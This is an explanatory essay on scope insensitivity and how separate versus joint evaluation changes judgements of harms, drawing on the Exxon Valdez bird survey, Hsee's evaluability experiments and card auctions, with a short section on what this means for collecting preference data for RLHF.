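# Which judgement is the real preference when the form of the question changes sensitivity to the size of a harm

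## What scope sensitivity is and how the form of a question changes it

Scope sensitivity is how much a person's judgement about a harm or benefit changes with the size of that harm or benefit, for instance when the number of victims goes up. When the size changes a great deal and the judgement hardly moves, economists and psychologists call this scope insensitivity. How much of it they find depends on how they ask. People who judge one harm by itself often give nearly the same answer whether it affects few or many, while people who see two harms side by side tend to take the numbers into account. It is not obvious which of these answers, if either, is the person's real preference.

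The standard example is a survey about birds. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in March 1989, Exxon expected the government to put a money value on the damage by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described public good. The company hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to test whether the method works. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the results. In May and June 1991, the group recruited shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta and gave them a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. It described a federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, explained that the cost would reach consumers as higher prices, and asked for the most the household would agree to pay each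 year. Each shopper saw one of three versions, assigned at random, which differed only in whether 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year.

The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups. Each group had a little over 280 usable answers, and the researchers found no significant difference between any two groups when they tested the raw offers.

Carson (1997), an economist who defends the survey method, criticises the study in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. Shoppers filled in the forms themselves in a mall, and a few very large offers distort the averages. After trimming the extreme offers, he finds that payments rose by about $8.50 for each extra percentage point of the bird population saved. Each version of the survey also gave the deaths both as a count and as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration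 route, and the three shares read "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". A shopper who went by the shares might well have thought the three cases were similar. Carson still concedes that, for anyone willing to accept a quick mall survey as evidence, this one probably counts in favour of insensitivity, which seems right. The study is decent evidence that a hundredfold difference in the number of deaths changed the answers very little, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

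### Putting a number on it

Economists measure sensitivity to size with scope elasticity, the percentage change in a stated value for a one per cent change in magnitude. An elasticity of 0 means that size has no effect, and 1 means that the stated value grows in proportion to size. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, give the example of an elasticity of 0.4, where a 10 per cent improvement in the environment goes with a 4 per cent rise in what people will pay.

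Percentages become awkward when the change is as large as a hundredfold, because the result depends on which end one starts from. Logarithms avoid the problem. For the smallest and largest bird groups the calculation is:

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

The elasticity depends somewhat on the formula. Dugstad and colleagues use a midpoint formula, which divides each change by the average of its two end values and gives about 0.05 for the birds. Both figures are close to zero. If the shoppers' offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, $80 for 2,000 birds would have implied $8,000 for 200,000. An elasticity of 0.4 would have implied about $500.

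Even readings of the data that favour sensitivity show only a little of it. One of the two statistical models that Desvousges and colleagues fitted predicts $81 for the smallest number of birds and $123 for the largest, an elasticity of 0.09. Schkade and Payne later gave the same questionnaire to about 90 people who thought aloud as they answered. When Carson dropped the two highest offers from their data, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88, an elasticity of about 0.11.

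No agreed threshold separates a reasonable elasticity from an unreasonable one. Dugstad and colleagues explain that standard economic theory leads one to expect an elasticity between 0 and 1, and allows it to be arbitrarily close to 0. Some economists have proposed a minimum of 0.2, which Dugstad and colleagues call ad hoc. They consider the estimates of 0.13 to 0.58 from their own Norwegian survey on renewable energy plausible. A low elasticity therefore does not by itself prove that anyone has made a mistake. Showing that the shoppers made one would take a further argument about how much more 200,000 birds ought to be worth to them.

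### One harm at a time, or two together

Each shopper in Atlanta judged one number without seeing any other. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls this separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, a person sees two or more options together and can compare them. The two are ends of a continuum. A house-hunter who views homes one at a time still remembers last week's house, so her judgement of today's is partly a comparison.

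The same thing happens in surveys. An external scope test, such as the bird study, compares answers from different people who each saw one magnitude. An internal scope test asks the same person about several magnitudes, so the person can recall an earlier answer and adjust later ones to fit, even if the questions come one after another. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who started the dispute over scope in the 1980s, argued, according to Carson, that survey researchers had overlooked insensitivity because they had asked the same people about different sizes of the good.

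An elicitation format consists of an evaluation mode, which is either separate or joint, and a response scale. The response scale is the kind of answer a person has to give, such as a rating, a sum of money or a choice. A researcher can change the response scale without changing the evaluation mode, as Desvousges and colleagues did in a companion survey about oil spills. Some shoppers named the most they would pay for a clean-up programme, and others said yes or no to a sum printed on the form, which ranged from $10 to $1,000. Every shopper saw only one programme, so the evaluation was separate throughout.

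Many experiments change both whether people see the options together or separately and whether they choose or rate, so it is unclear which change produced the difference in their answers. The original demonstration that preferences can reverse between separate and joint evaluation has this flaw. In 1992, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over the revenue from a vacant lot. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. Of the people who saw both settlements and chose between them, 75 per cent found the unequal one more acceptable. When people saw the settlements one at a time and rated them, 71 per cent rated the equal split higher.

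A later experiment by Hsee removes the doubt, at least for its own case, because participants gave a salary in every condition and only the number of candidates they saw changed. They played the owner of a consulting firm and said how much they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9.

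| | Salary offered to the candidate with 70 programs | Salary offered to the candidate with 10 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates in view | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate in view | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Hsee and colleagues attribute the reversal to the evaluation mode because the response scale stayed fixed. Their explanation is evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a given level of something is good or bad without a comparison. A count of programs is harder to judge this way than a grade average. Counts of dead birds seem similarly hard to judge. But the programmers differed on two attributes and nobody was harmed, so the experiment parallels the bird survey without testing it. The bird survey had no joint condition, so it doesn't show what the same shoppers would have offered if they had seen all three numbers.

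### Why the disagreement matters for training AI

Developers of AI systems use judgements like these as training data. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down what people want from an AI model's outputs as a precise mathematical objective, so data on people's preferences serves as a proxy. In outline, people judge a set of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to score any output. Further training then pushes the AI system towards outputs that score highly. Where the judgements are comparisons, a statistical formula turns them into scores.

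*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a paper on how to collect feedback, defines the two main formats. Absolute scoring gives one response a score on a fixed scale, and pairwise preference picks the better of two responses. The formats differ in both evaluation mode and response scale, so either difference could explain a gap between their results, as in the experiment with the neighbours. Labelling decisions also determine which distinctions a reward model can learn, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning. Suppose that raters give the same score to a response that would harm 50 people and to one that would harm 5,000 when they see each alone, but always call the second worse when they see both. The scores give a reward model no basis for telling the two responses apart, but the comparisons do. A developer who collects both kinds of data still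 has to decide what to do where they conflict.

### Four things "the real preference" can mean

The question of which format reveals what people really prefer is ambiguous, because "really prefer" has at least four meanings.

A preference might be a state that exists before anyone asks about it and that a good question measures. Desvousges and colleagues' test assumes this, since it supposes that respondents have "well-defined, well-behaved preferences" about the environment. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, whom Carson quotes, say that if a question reveals a true valuation, it should make no difference whether people answer it alone or along with other questions. If preferences are like this, two formats that produce different answers cannot both be right, and both may be wrong. It is also hard to check. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers on the bird survey, wrote in a foreword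 to its 2010 edition that the true value can never be observed.

A person's "real preference" might also mean the one they would have after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. A shopper who spends ten or twelve minutes on a questionnaire in a mall may not get close to that. In this sense, a question format is better if its answers are closer to the preference the person would end up with. Carson leans toward this view when he says that whoever designs a survey about a public good has a duty to make sure people clearly understand what they are paying for.

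Some writers care instead about welfare, meaning what is good for the person who answers. Welfare can differ from even a fully considered preference, because people sometimes knowingly want to give up something of their own for others. Welfare is most suitable as a standard when people choose things for themselves and live with the results. It suits the bird survey poorly, because the birds bear the harm and the shopper's own life will be much the same whichever number was on the form.

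Finally, the question might create the preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, according to which people form a preference as they answer, from whatever considerations seem relevant, because they have no complete ranking of everything to consult. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. It differs from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. If the shoppers constructed their preferences as they answered, a different format might have led them to construct different ones, and they had no earlier preference that would show which was really theirs.

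People who disagree about scope insensitivity are often answering different ones of these questions while appearing to answer the same one. Someone who calls a shopper's answer of $88 for 200,000 birds an error may mean that the shopper would not stand by it after thinking about what 200,000 birds amounts to. This could be true even if, as others may mean when they call the answer accurate, it correctly reflects how strongly the same shopper felt about dying birds that afternoon.

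## Why side-by-side comparison makes people respond to magnitude

The shoppers in Atlanta presumably knew that it is worse for 200,000 birds to die than for 2,000, but they probably did not know whether 2,000 is a lot. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, traces the difference between separate and joint evaluation to such gaps in knowledge. People can judge a single option only if they have something to compare its number with, such as a typical value or the best and worst values that occur. Otherwise, they may understand the number and know which direction is better, but still have no idea how good or bad it is. Hsee and colleagues mention a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 in a country whose prices he does not know. He knows what a dollar is worth, but not whether the room is cheap. Hearing that the hotel next door charges $90 would give him a price to compare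 it with.

To test the role of background information, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a fictional foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Every student learned that the applicant had taken an exam, that it was a good measure of potential, and that higher scores were better. Each student saw only one score, and the students differed in what they knew about other people's scores.

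| What the students knew | Rating for a score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

When students had no background information about the scores, 300 extra points raised the rating by only 0.7, and the ratings of no two scores differed significantly. Students who knew the average distinguished only between scores below it and scores above it. Students who knew the best and worst scores gave significantly different ratings to all four. This is the evaluability experiment closest to the bird survey, because only one number varied and nobody compared two cases. Although the students had good reason to care about the score, most of their sensitivity to it depended on knowing the range.

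Hsee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the birds. They argue that the shoppers knew nothing that would help them judge a death toll, so all three tolls made about the same impression. The shoppers were in fact also told what share of the bird population each toll represented, but all three shares were small enough to leave a similar impression. Hsee and colleagues predict that the numbers would have mattered more if the same people had judged all three, or if the shoppers had known more about endangered birds. For the first prediction, they cite Frederick and Fischhoff, who found that people were much more sensitive to the size of a good when each person valued several sizes than when each valued only one.

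### How a change of weight can reverse the order

When only one attribute varies, a lack of background information can make people's answers less sensitive to its size, but there is no reason for it to reverse their preferences. A reversal requires a second attribute that people can judge without a comparison. Hsee and colleagues give a made-up example with two conservation programmes. The first saves 20 per cent of the 50,000 endangered birds in one forest, or 10,000 birds. The second saves 80 per cent of the 5,000 in another forest, or 4,000 birds. The number of birds saved is hard to judge alone, but the percentage is easy because 20 per cent sounds low and 80 per cent sounds high.

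The value that a person puts on a programme can be written as a weighted sum:

V = w × N + (1 − w) × P

N is a score out of 10 for the number of birds saved, P is a score out of 10 for the percentage saved, and w is the weight on the number, between 0 and 1. Suppose that 10,000 birds score 8 and 4,000 birds score 4, while 20 per cent scores 2 and 80 per cent scores 8. Suppose also that the number gets a weight of 0.2 when people see one programme and 0.7 when they see both. (All of these scores and weights are invented.)

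| | First programme (10,000 birds, 20 per cent) | Second programme (4,000 birds, 80 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One programme in view, w = 0.2 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Both programmes in view, w = 0.7 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 |

The first programme's lead over the second is 4w − 6(1 − w), or 10w − 6, so people prefer the first programme only when w is above 0.6. If w rose from 0.2 to 0.5, people would become more sensitive to the number but still prefer the second programme.

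Saying that people give the number of birds a low weight is a simplification, because Hsee's hypothesis is strictly about the scores. A person who sees one programme and cannot tell whether 4,000 birds is many or few will score it near the middle, perhaps 5, and someone else will do the same with 10,000. The number then adds the same amount to both totals and has no effect on which is higher, just as if its weight were zero. But a low weight suggests that people don't care how many birds survive, while on Hsee's hypothesis they may care a great deal and be unable to turn the number into a judgement.

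The hypothesis also predicts the direction of reversals. People should favour the option that is better on the easy-to-evaluate attribute when they judge the options separately, and shift towards the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute when they judge them together. A shift the other way would count against the hypothesis.

### Dictionaries, CD changers and dinner plates

Hsee's 1996 paper begins with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were music students planning to spend between $10 and $50, and to say how much they would pay. Some priced both dictionaries and the rest priced only one.

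Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, and the difference was large compared with the variation in their answers (t = 7.11). Students who saw only one offered more for the clean copy, but the evidence for this difference was weak (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). The change in preference between the two conditions was highly significant (t = 4.56). The larger dictionary therefore clearly lost its advantage when students saw it alone, but it is less clear that they valued it below the clean copy.

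This fits the hypothesis, but so would other explanations in which people pay more attention to torn covers when they have nothing to compare. A better test is to change only how easy an attribute is to judge. Hsee did this with two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01 per cent. All 202 students were told that lower distortion means better sound. Those who were told nothing more showed the usual reversal. Within this group, students who saw both machines offered $228 for the better-sounding one and $204 for the 20-disc one. Students who saw only one machine offered $212 and $256 respectively.

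Hsee told the other students that most CD changers have ratings between 0.002 and 0.012 per cent. These students valued the better-sounding machine more whether they saw both machines ($222 to $186) or only one ($222 to $177). Knowing the range let them judge a rating without a second machine for comparison. In a test with televisions, there was no reversal when the ratings for picture clarity and warranty were both meaningless numbers, but one appeared once Hsee explained that the warranty rating was a number of months.

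These experiments are the best evidence for the hypothesis. They also show that comparison is only one way to make people respond to a number.

The dictionaries and CD changers involved a trade-off, so a student could sensibly prefer either option. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, removed the trade-off. He asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale in a shop where dinnerware sets normally cost between $30 and $60. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken. Anyone who bought the larger set could throw away the 9 broken pieces and still have 31 intact ones, six cups and a saucer more than in the smaller set.

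Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the 24 pieces and $23.25 for the 40. Students who saw both offered $29.70 and $32.03. Both differences were statistically significant. Hsee argues that few students know how many pieces of dinnerware is a good number, but everyone can see that a set with broken pieces is incomplete. He also points out that the students who saw one set did not knowingly prefer less, since only the experimenter, who has both groups' answers, can see that the group shown more pieces offered less.

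Broken saucers might also make a buyer suspect that the rest of the set is shoddy, but this cannot explain a similar result Hsee obtained with ice cream, where nothing was damaged. He showed 69 students drawings of 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, 7 ounces overflowing a 5-ounce cup, or both. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7, while those who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7.

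### Real money, and people who know the market

The participants in these studies were all students naming prices for things they would never have to buy. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (Alevy, List and Adamowicz, 2010) reports an experiment in which visitors to a sports card show in Orlando, Florida, made real bids on bundles of baseball cards. The smaller bundle held ten cards from 1982, worth about $15 by price-guide value. The larger held the same ten cards and three others in poor condition, and was worth about $18. Some visitors bid on one bundle, and others bid on both, knowing that if they won both, a coin toss would decide which bid counted.

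The auction gave people a reason to bid exactly what the cards were worth to them. The organiser ranked the bids and drew one at random, and everyone who had bid more than that amount bought the cards at that price. A person's bid therefore determined whether they bought the cards but not how much they paid.

| | Average bid for 10 cards | Average bid for 13 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dealers, one bundle in view | $4.05 | $1.82 |
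| Non-dealers, both bundles in view | $2.89 | $3.32 |
| Dealers, one bundle in view | $3.52 | $3.36 |
| Dealers, both bundles in view | $3.21 | $3.48 |

Among ordinary visitors who saw only one bundle, the average bid for the bundle with three extra cards was less than half the average bid for the smaller bundle. Among those who saw both, it was 43 cents higher. Both differences were significant at the 1 per cent level. Seeing both bundles raised bids for the larger one, but it also lowered bids for the smaller one by more than a dollar.

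Professional dealers' bids were much more consistent. Their bids for the two bundles in isolation did not differ significantly. When they saw both, they bid slightly more for the larger one, a difference that was significant in one statistical test but not in another (p = 0.14). Another 15 dealers paid $3 to choose a bundle instead of bidding, and all of them chose the 13 cards. Alevy and colleagues suggest that experience gives dealers their own standard of value, so they depend less on the other options they are shown. Hsee had guessed that the same would be true of people in the ice cream business.

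An earlier version of the auction, by List, also helps test whether the three bad cards made bidders doubt the ten good ones. An independent company had graded every card and bidders could see the grades, so they had no need to guess the quality of the good cards from the state of the bad ones. The 13 cards still fetched more when people saw them beside the other bundle than when they saw them alone, which suggests that guesses about quality are not the whole explanation.

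Alevy and colleagues removed the grades for their own experiment, and the reversal among non-dealers was stronger. When bidders saw only one bundle, bids for the smaller bundle were 58 per cent higher than bids for the larger one if grades were given, and 122 per cent higher if they were not. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but the two figures come from separate experiments and the bidders may have differed in other ways.

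### From cards to wetlands

Alevy and colleagues then tried the same design on public goods, which is closer to the bird survey. Visitors to an open day at the University of Maryland read about a plan to clean up 500 acres of wetland in the Chesapeake Bay. A larger version of the plan added a partial clean-up of another 50 acres. In a second survey, students at the university read about permanently preserving 500 acres of farmland, with or without preserving another 50 acres for five years. People who saw one version said whether they would contribute a fixed sum, which was $50 for farmland and either $50 or $100 for wetland. People who saw both versions could choose either at the same price, or neither.

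| | Would pay for the smaller programme (seen alone) | Would pay for the larger programme (seen alone) | Chose the smaller (both in view) | Chose the larger (both in view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 64% | 62% | 30% | 48% |
| Farmland | 58% | 51% | 17% | 53% |
| Both surveys together | 62% | 58% | 26% | 49% |

When people saw only one version, none of the differences was significant. When they saw both, they favoured the larger programme for farmland (p = 0.02) and in the combined data (p = 0.01), but the preference for the larger wetland programme could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Of those who saw both versions, 75 per cent were willing to contribute something, compared with 60 per cent of those who saw one, so the format affected whether people gave as well as what they chose.

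Alevy and colleagues interpret the answers in isolation as insensitivity to scope, but the evidence for this is thin. The extra land was a tenth of the original area and got worse treatment. Even a person whose valuation rose in strict proportion to the area would have valued the larger programme only about 10 per cent more, a difference that two groups of about a hundred people answering yes or no to a fixed price would be unlikely to reveal. The joint answers are more informative. About a third of those who contributed chose the smaller programme, even though the larger one cost the same and included all of it. So seeing two options side by side does not guarantee that people will respond to the amounts.

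### Surveys that show several options

In a choice experiment, a survey method used by economists, people compare options that differ on several attributes, usually including cost. The researcher infers from their choices what each attribute is worth to them. In contingent valuation, people are normally asked about only one programme. Foster and Mourato (2003), in *Elicitation Format and Sensitivity to Scope*, used both methods to value two nested public goods, one of which included the other. They ran a separate contingent valuation survey for each good and a parallel choice experiment that covered both.

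The choice experiment produced values that were more sensitive to scope than those from contingent valuation. Its value for the more inclusive good was significantly higher, and its value for the less inclusive one was significantly lower. A general tendency to offer more money in one format would not explain this, because it would shift both values in the same direction. But the two methods differ in response scale as well as in evaluation mode, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the goods together as cleanly as Hsee's experiments do.

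Reported results from choice experiments can also overstate how sensitive people are. Dugstad and colleagues looked at ten choice experiments on environmental goods and 22 on wind power, and calculated the scope elasticities that their results implied. Many of the studies had assumed the answer. They used a linear model, in which the benefit of an option is

U = a × q − b × cost

where q is the amount of the good, and a and b are numbers that the researcher estimates from people's choices. The most that a person would pay for an increase Δq is the cost that exactly cancels the benefit, which is (a/b) × Δq. Twice the increase is worth exactly twice as much, so the elasticity is 1 by construction. Provided that people respond to the attribute at all, the model will report proportional sensitivity, even if they would really pay almost as much for half the improvement.

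Four of the ten environmental studies used only a linear model. The studies with more flexible models mostly imply elasticities between 0 and 1, such as 0.51 for the number of moose that a hunter can expect to meet, 0.80 for the area of protected coral reef, and 0.23 for the abundance of young fish in a restored kelp forest. The exception is a study of forest loss from climate change, which implies elasticities of 1.15 and 1.29. In several wind power studies, the number or height of the turbines had no significant effect on people's choices, even though people saw the options together. None of the 22 wind power studies discusses sensitivity to scope. Dugstad and colleagues did not set out to cover the whole literature, so these figures are better treated as illustrations than as typical values.

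Most of the significant estimates are well above the 0.02 to 0.11 of the bird survey and its follow-up. The difference can't be attributed to the format alone, because the surveys also involve different goods, amounts and people. Foster and Mourato's comparison is better evidence of the format's effect because the goods were the same.

### Asking about one person first

If comparison makes people sensitive to numbers, a charity could try to get the same effect by having donors make their own comparison. In a technique called unit asking, the charity first asks how much a donor would give to help one person, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. Hsee and colleagues introduced it in 2013 to make donations reflect the number in need, and some early studies reported larger gifts.

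Later results have been disappointing. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking: An unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity*, Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023) studied the original technique and an extension that asks each person a series of donation questions. Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) ran three studies with 3,442 participants, who played policymakers dividing help among local aid projects. In the first two, people who had first considered a single unit were less motivated to help the larger number than people who had considered only the larger number, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

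One possible reason is that unit asking supplies the wrong comparison. A donor who has just thought about one child can tell that a group is more than one, and may give more because of it. But this doesn't help her judge whether 20 children is a large group or a small one, nor does it help a donor whose form mentions 200. If the evaluability hypothesis is right, the two donors might well give similar amounts. This explanation doesn't account for the drop in motivation that Moche and colleagues found, and testing it would require an experiment that also told donors how large such groups usually are.

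The effect of format on how much a number counts is well established, at least for consumer goods. The evidence for harms is thinner and less direct. All of these experiments compare one set of answers with another, and hardly any include an independent standard that would show which set is correct. The dinnerware experiment comes closest, because 31 intact pieces that include the other 24 are plainly no worse than the 24. No similar standard shows how much more someone should pay to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. The shoppers might have given the number too little weight because they could not judge it, but if they had seen all three numbers, they might have given it too much because of distinction bias, a tendency to overrate differences that stand out only in a side-by-side comparison.

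## The case that scope-insensitive answers are errors

Anyone who says the shoppers in Atlanta made a mistake needs a standard that their answers failed to meet. A modest standard is that people should judge more harm to be worse, even if only slightly. A shopper who would offer $80 to save 2,000 birds and $80.01 to save 200,000 meets it. A stricter standard is that people should judge a much larger harm to be noticeably worse, so that the difference affects what they say or do. The strictest is that they should judge it worse in proportion to its size, so the same shopper would have to offer $8,000 to save 200,000 birds.

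The bird survey cannot show that anyone failed the modest demand, which is to treat more harm as worse. Offers varied so much from shopper to shopper that groups of about 280 were too small to detect a rise of a dollar or two. Kahneman has pointed out the opposite problem, that a large enough survey will detect a rise in the average even if only a small share of respondents take the number into account. Carson and Mitchell described a survey about chlorinated drinking water in which payments rose from $3.78 to $15.23 as the risk of death rose about 600-fold, an elasticity of about 0.22. These respondents did treat more harm as worse, but Kahneman and his colleagues still thought the effect far too small. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the stricter demands, but the critics' most rigorous argument supports only the modest one.

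### Paying less for more

The argument from dominance is about someone who values a set of things below a part of the same set.

1. The larger set contains everything in the smaller one, plus some extra items.
2. The person believes that the extra items are worth something to her, even when she already has the rest.
3. The value of the larger set is the value of the smaller one plus whatever the extra items add to it.
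4. Therefore, if she values the larger set below the smaller one, at least one of her valuations is wrong by her own standards.

In symbols, with A for the smaller set and B for the extra items:

V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B, given A)

The last term can be tiny and can shrink as A grows, but as long as it is above zero, the larger set is worth more. The argument does not require value to rise in proportion to quantity.

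People who saw only one option broke this rule in the dinnerware and baseball card experiments. Hsee concedes that this is not strictly a violation of dominance, because they did not do it knowingly. But Alevy and colleagues assigned visitors at the card show to the bundles at random, so unless the result was chance, the lower average bid for 13 cards means that some visitors would have bid less for the 13 than for the 10. That would still be an error even though they didn't know they were making it, just as a diner can add up a bill wrongly without knowing it.

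Some results of this kind do not involve dominance. In another of Hsee's experiments, students imagined receiving a farewell gift from a friend and rated the friend's generosity from 0 to 6. The average rating was 5.63 for a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, but 5.00 for a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Hsee thinks only the cost should matter to generosity. But the coat does not include the scarf, so neither gift dominates the other, and a student might reasonably have taken the question to be how generous the gift was for a scarf.

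A more serious reply to the dominance argument is that people may treat the bad items as evidence about the good ones. In an invented example, a bidder thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that ten cards are in excellent condition and worth $15, and a 20 per cent chance that they are worn and worth $5. She values them at 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = $13. Seeing three battered cards in the same bundle might lower her estimate of the chance that the ten are in excellent condition to 40 per cent. The ten cards are then worth 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = $9 to her, and $3 for the other three brings the total to $12. She therefore bids less for the larger bundle without making a mistake. The first premise is false because, as far as she can tell, the ten cards in the larger bundle are not as good as the ten on their own.

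List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, ran the auction with the cards' grades in view, so bidders could learn little about the other ten cards from the three bad ones. Non-dealers who saw one bundle still bid an average of $4.85 for the ten cards and $3.06 for the thirteen, a gap of $1.79. When Alevy and colleagues hid the grades of the same cards, the gap was $2.23. The wider gap fits both the reply about quality and the evaluability hypothesis, since bidders without grades have more to guess at. Guesses about quality may well account for part of the gap without grades, but they leave a good deal of it unexplained, because much of the gap was there even when bidders could see the grades.

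People also break the rule with harms, even when they have experienced both options. Kahneman and his colleagues had participants hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. Participants also held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C. A substantial majority later chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

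When the researchers questioned the participants afterwards, they found that the participants had noticed that the longer trial lasted longer but had not realised that it included the shorter one. A defender could say that the participants cared about how the experience ended, in which case the extra 30 seconds did not make it worse for them, but their choice looks more like an oversight than a considered taste for gentle endings.

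None of this shows that a flat answer is an error. Alevy and colleagues call the effect of evaluation mode strong if people who see only one option value the smaller one more than the larger one, and weak if they value the two about equally. In both cases, people who see the options together favour the larger one. Only the strong effect violates dominance. The ordinary visitors to the card show displayed the strong effect, but the dealers and the people who answered the wetland and farmland surveys displayed only the weak one. Perhaps a partial clean-up of 50 acres doesn't put people off the way a broken saucer does.

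The bird survey found no significant reversal either. Dominance requires someone who values every extra bird to offer more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, but one extra cent would be enough.

### Judging the whole by a typical case

Flat answers need a different objection, and Kahneman's explanation of them provides one. When people think about a set of similar things, they immediately picture a typical member, but getting a sense of the total takes effort. The bird questionnaire probably made shoppers imagine something like an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers. On Kahneman's account, their feeling about that bird then determined how much they offered to pay. He calls this judgement by prototype. The imagined bird is just as pitiful whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, so the number has little or no effect.

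The same process can explain reversals, because someone who values a set by picturing a typical member is responding to its average value rather than its total. The price guide valued the ten baseball cards at about $1.50 each on average, and adding the three poor cards lowered the average to about $1.38. Someone who priced a bundle by its typical card would pay less for the thirteen cards than for the ten. If the three extra cards had been as good as the others, the average would not have changed, and that person would have paid the same for either bundle.

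The argument against flat answers then runs as follows.

1. The respondent believes that the number of victims matters to the question he is answering.
2. His answer comes from his feeling about a typical victim, which is the same whatever the number.
3. An answer that leaves out something he believes to matter does not fully express his preference.
4. Therefore his answer is an error by his own standards, even if nothing about it seems odd to him.

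The evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect. Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients to report their pain every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and to judge the whole procedure afterwards. The procedures lasted between 4 and 66 minutes, but their length barely correlated with the patients' overall judgements (0.03). The judgements correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain just before the end. Patients seem to have remembered a few moments and judged the whole procedure by those.

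Kahneman found similar neglect of quantity when people draw conclusions from samples of different sizes, and he argues that one explanation for all these cases is more credible than a separate one for each. That is a fair point, but it does not establish what the shoppers were thinking. The evaluability hypothesis predicts the same flat offers from a shopper who noticed the number but could not tell whether it was large or small. The students who rated a single exam score had no pitiful image to distract them, and their ratings hardly changed either. Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone who thinks flat answers are errors, because under both, a person can care about the number and still give an answer that does not reflect it.

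The first premise is more vulnerable. Kahneman treats it as common ground that people should pay more to save more birds. He may be right, but the survey had no question on whether the shoppers agreed. People's answers when they see several numbers side by side cannot settle the matter, because opponents say the comparison creates the concern about numbers. The survey question was also about payment, and a shopper might believe that 200,000 deaths are far worse than 2,000 without believing that her own household should pay more to prevent them.

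A better test would ask people whether the number of victims should affect their answer, and roughly how much, and then show each of them one case some time later. Suppose the answers did not vary with the number of victims, either among people who had said it should matter a great deal or among people who had said it should not matter. Only the first group would have made a mistake, because their answers did not meet their own standards.

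How much a person's answer should change with the size of the harm depends on what he believes. If he believes only that more deaths are worse, paying an extra cent is again enough. If he thinks a hundredfold increase is much worse, his answer should be noticeably different. It needs to be proportional only if he already thinks that the harm, or his payment, should grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

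Even people who do take the size of a harm into account may not use it as they would on reflection. Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of some species had fallen by a given percentage. They varied both the size of the decline and the popularity of the species. Some people rated how important the problem was, while others said how much of a $40 environmental contribution they would divert to that species. In both cases the two factors combined by addition:

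judgement = feeling about the species + adjustment for the size of the decline

It would make more sense to multiply the size of the loss by how much each animal matters. If each dolphin matters more to someone than each member of a less popular species, then going from a small decline to a large one should make a bigger difference for dolphins. In the experiment it made about the same difference for both. People seem to have considered the size of the loss separately from how much they cared about the animals. If this is typical, drawing attention to the number could change answers noticeably without making them anywhere near proportional to it.

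### Answers that cannot all be right

Flat answers can also be criticised without any theory about what goes on in people's heads. Each of the three average offers in the bird survey is reasonable by itself, but suppose one woman would make all three on separate occasions. She would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, or 4 cents a bird, but only $8 more to save another 198,000, or about 0.004 cents a bird.

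1. Her answers imply that one of the first 2,000 birds is worth as much to her as about 990 of the others.
2. She would not defend this exchange rate, because the birds are alike and nothing marks out the first 2,000.
3. Someone who cannot defend what a set of answers implies has to give up at least one of them.
4. Therefore at least one of her answers is an error.

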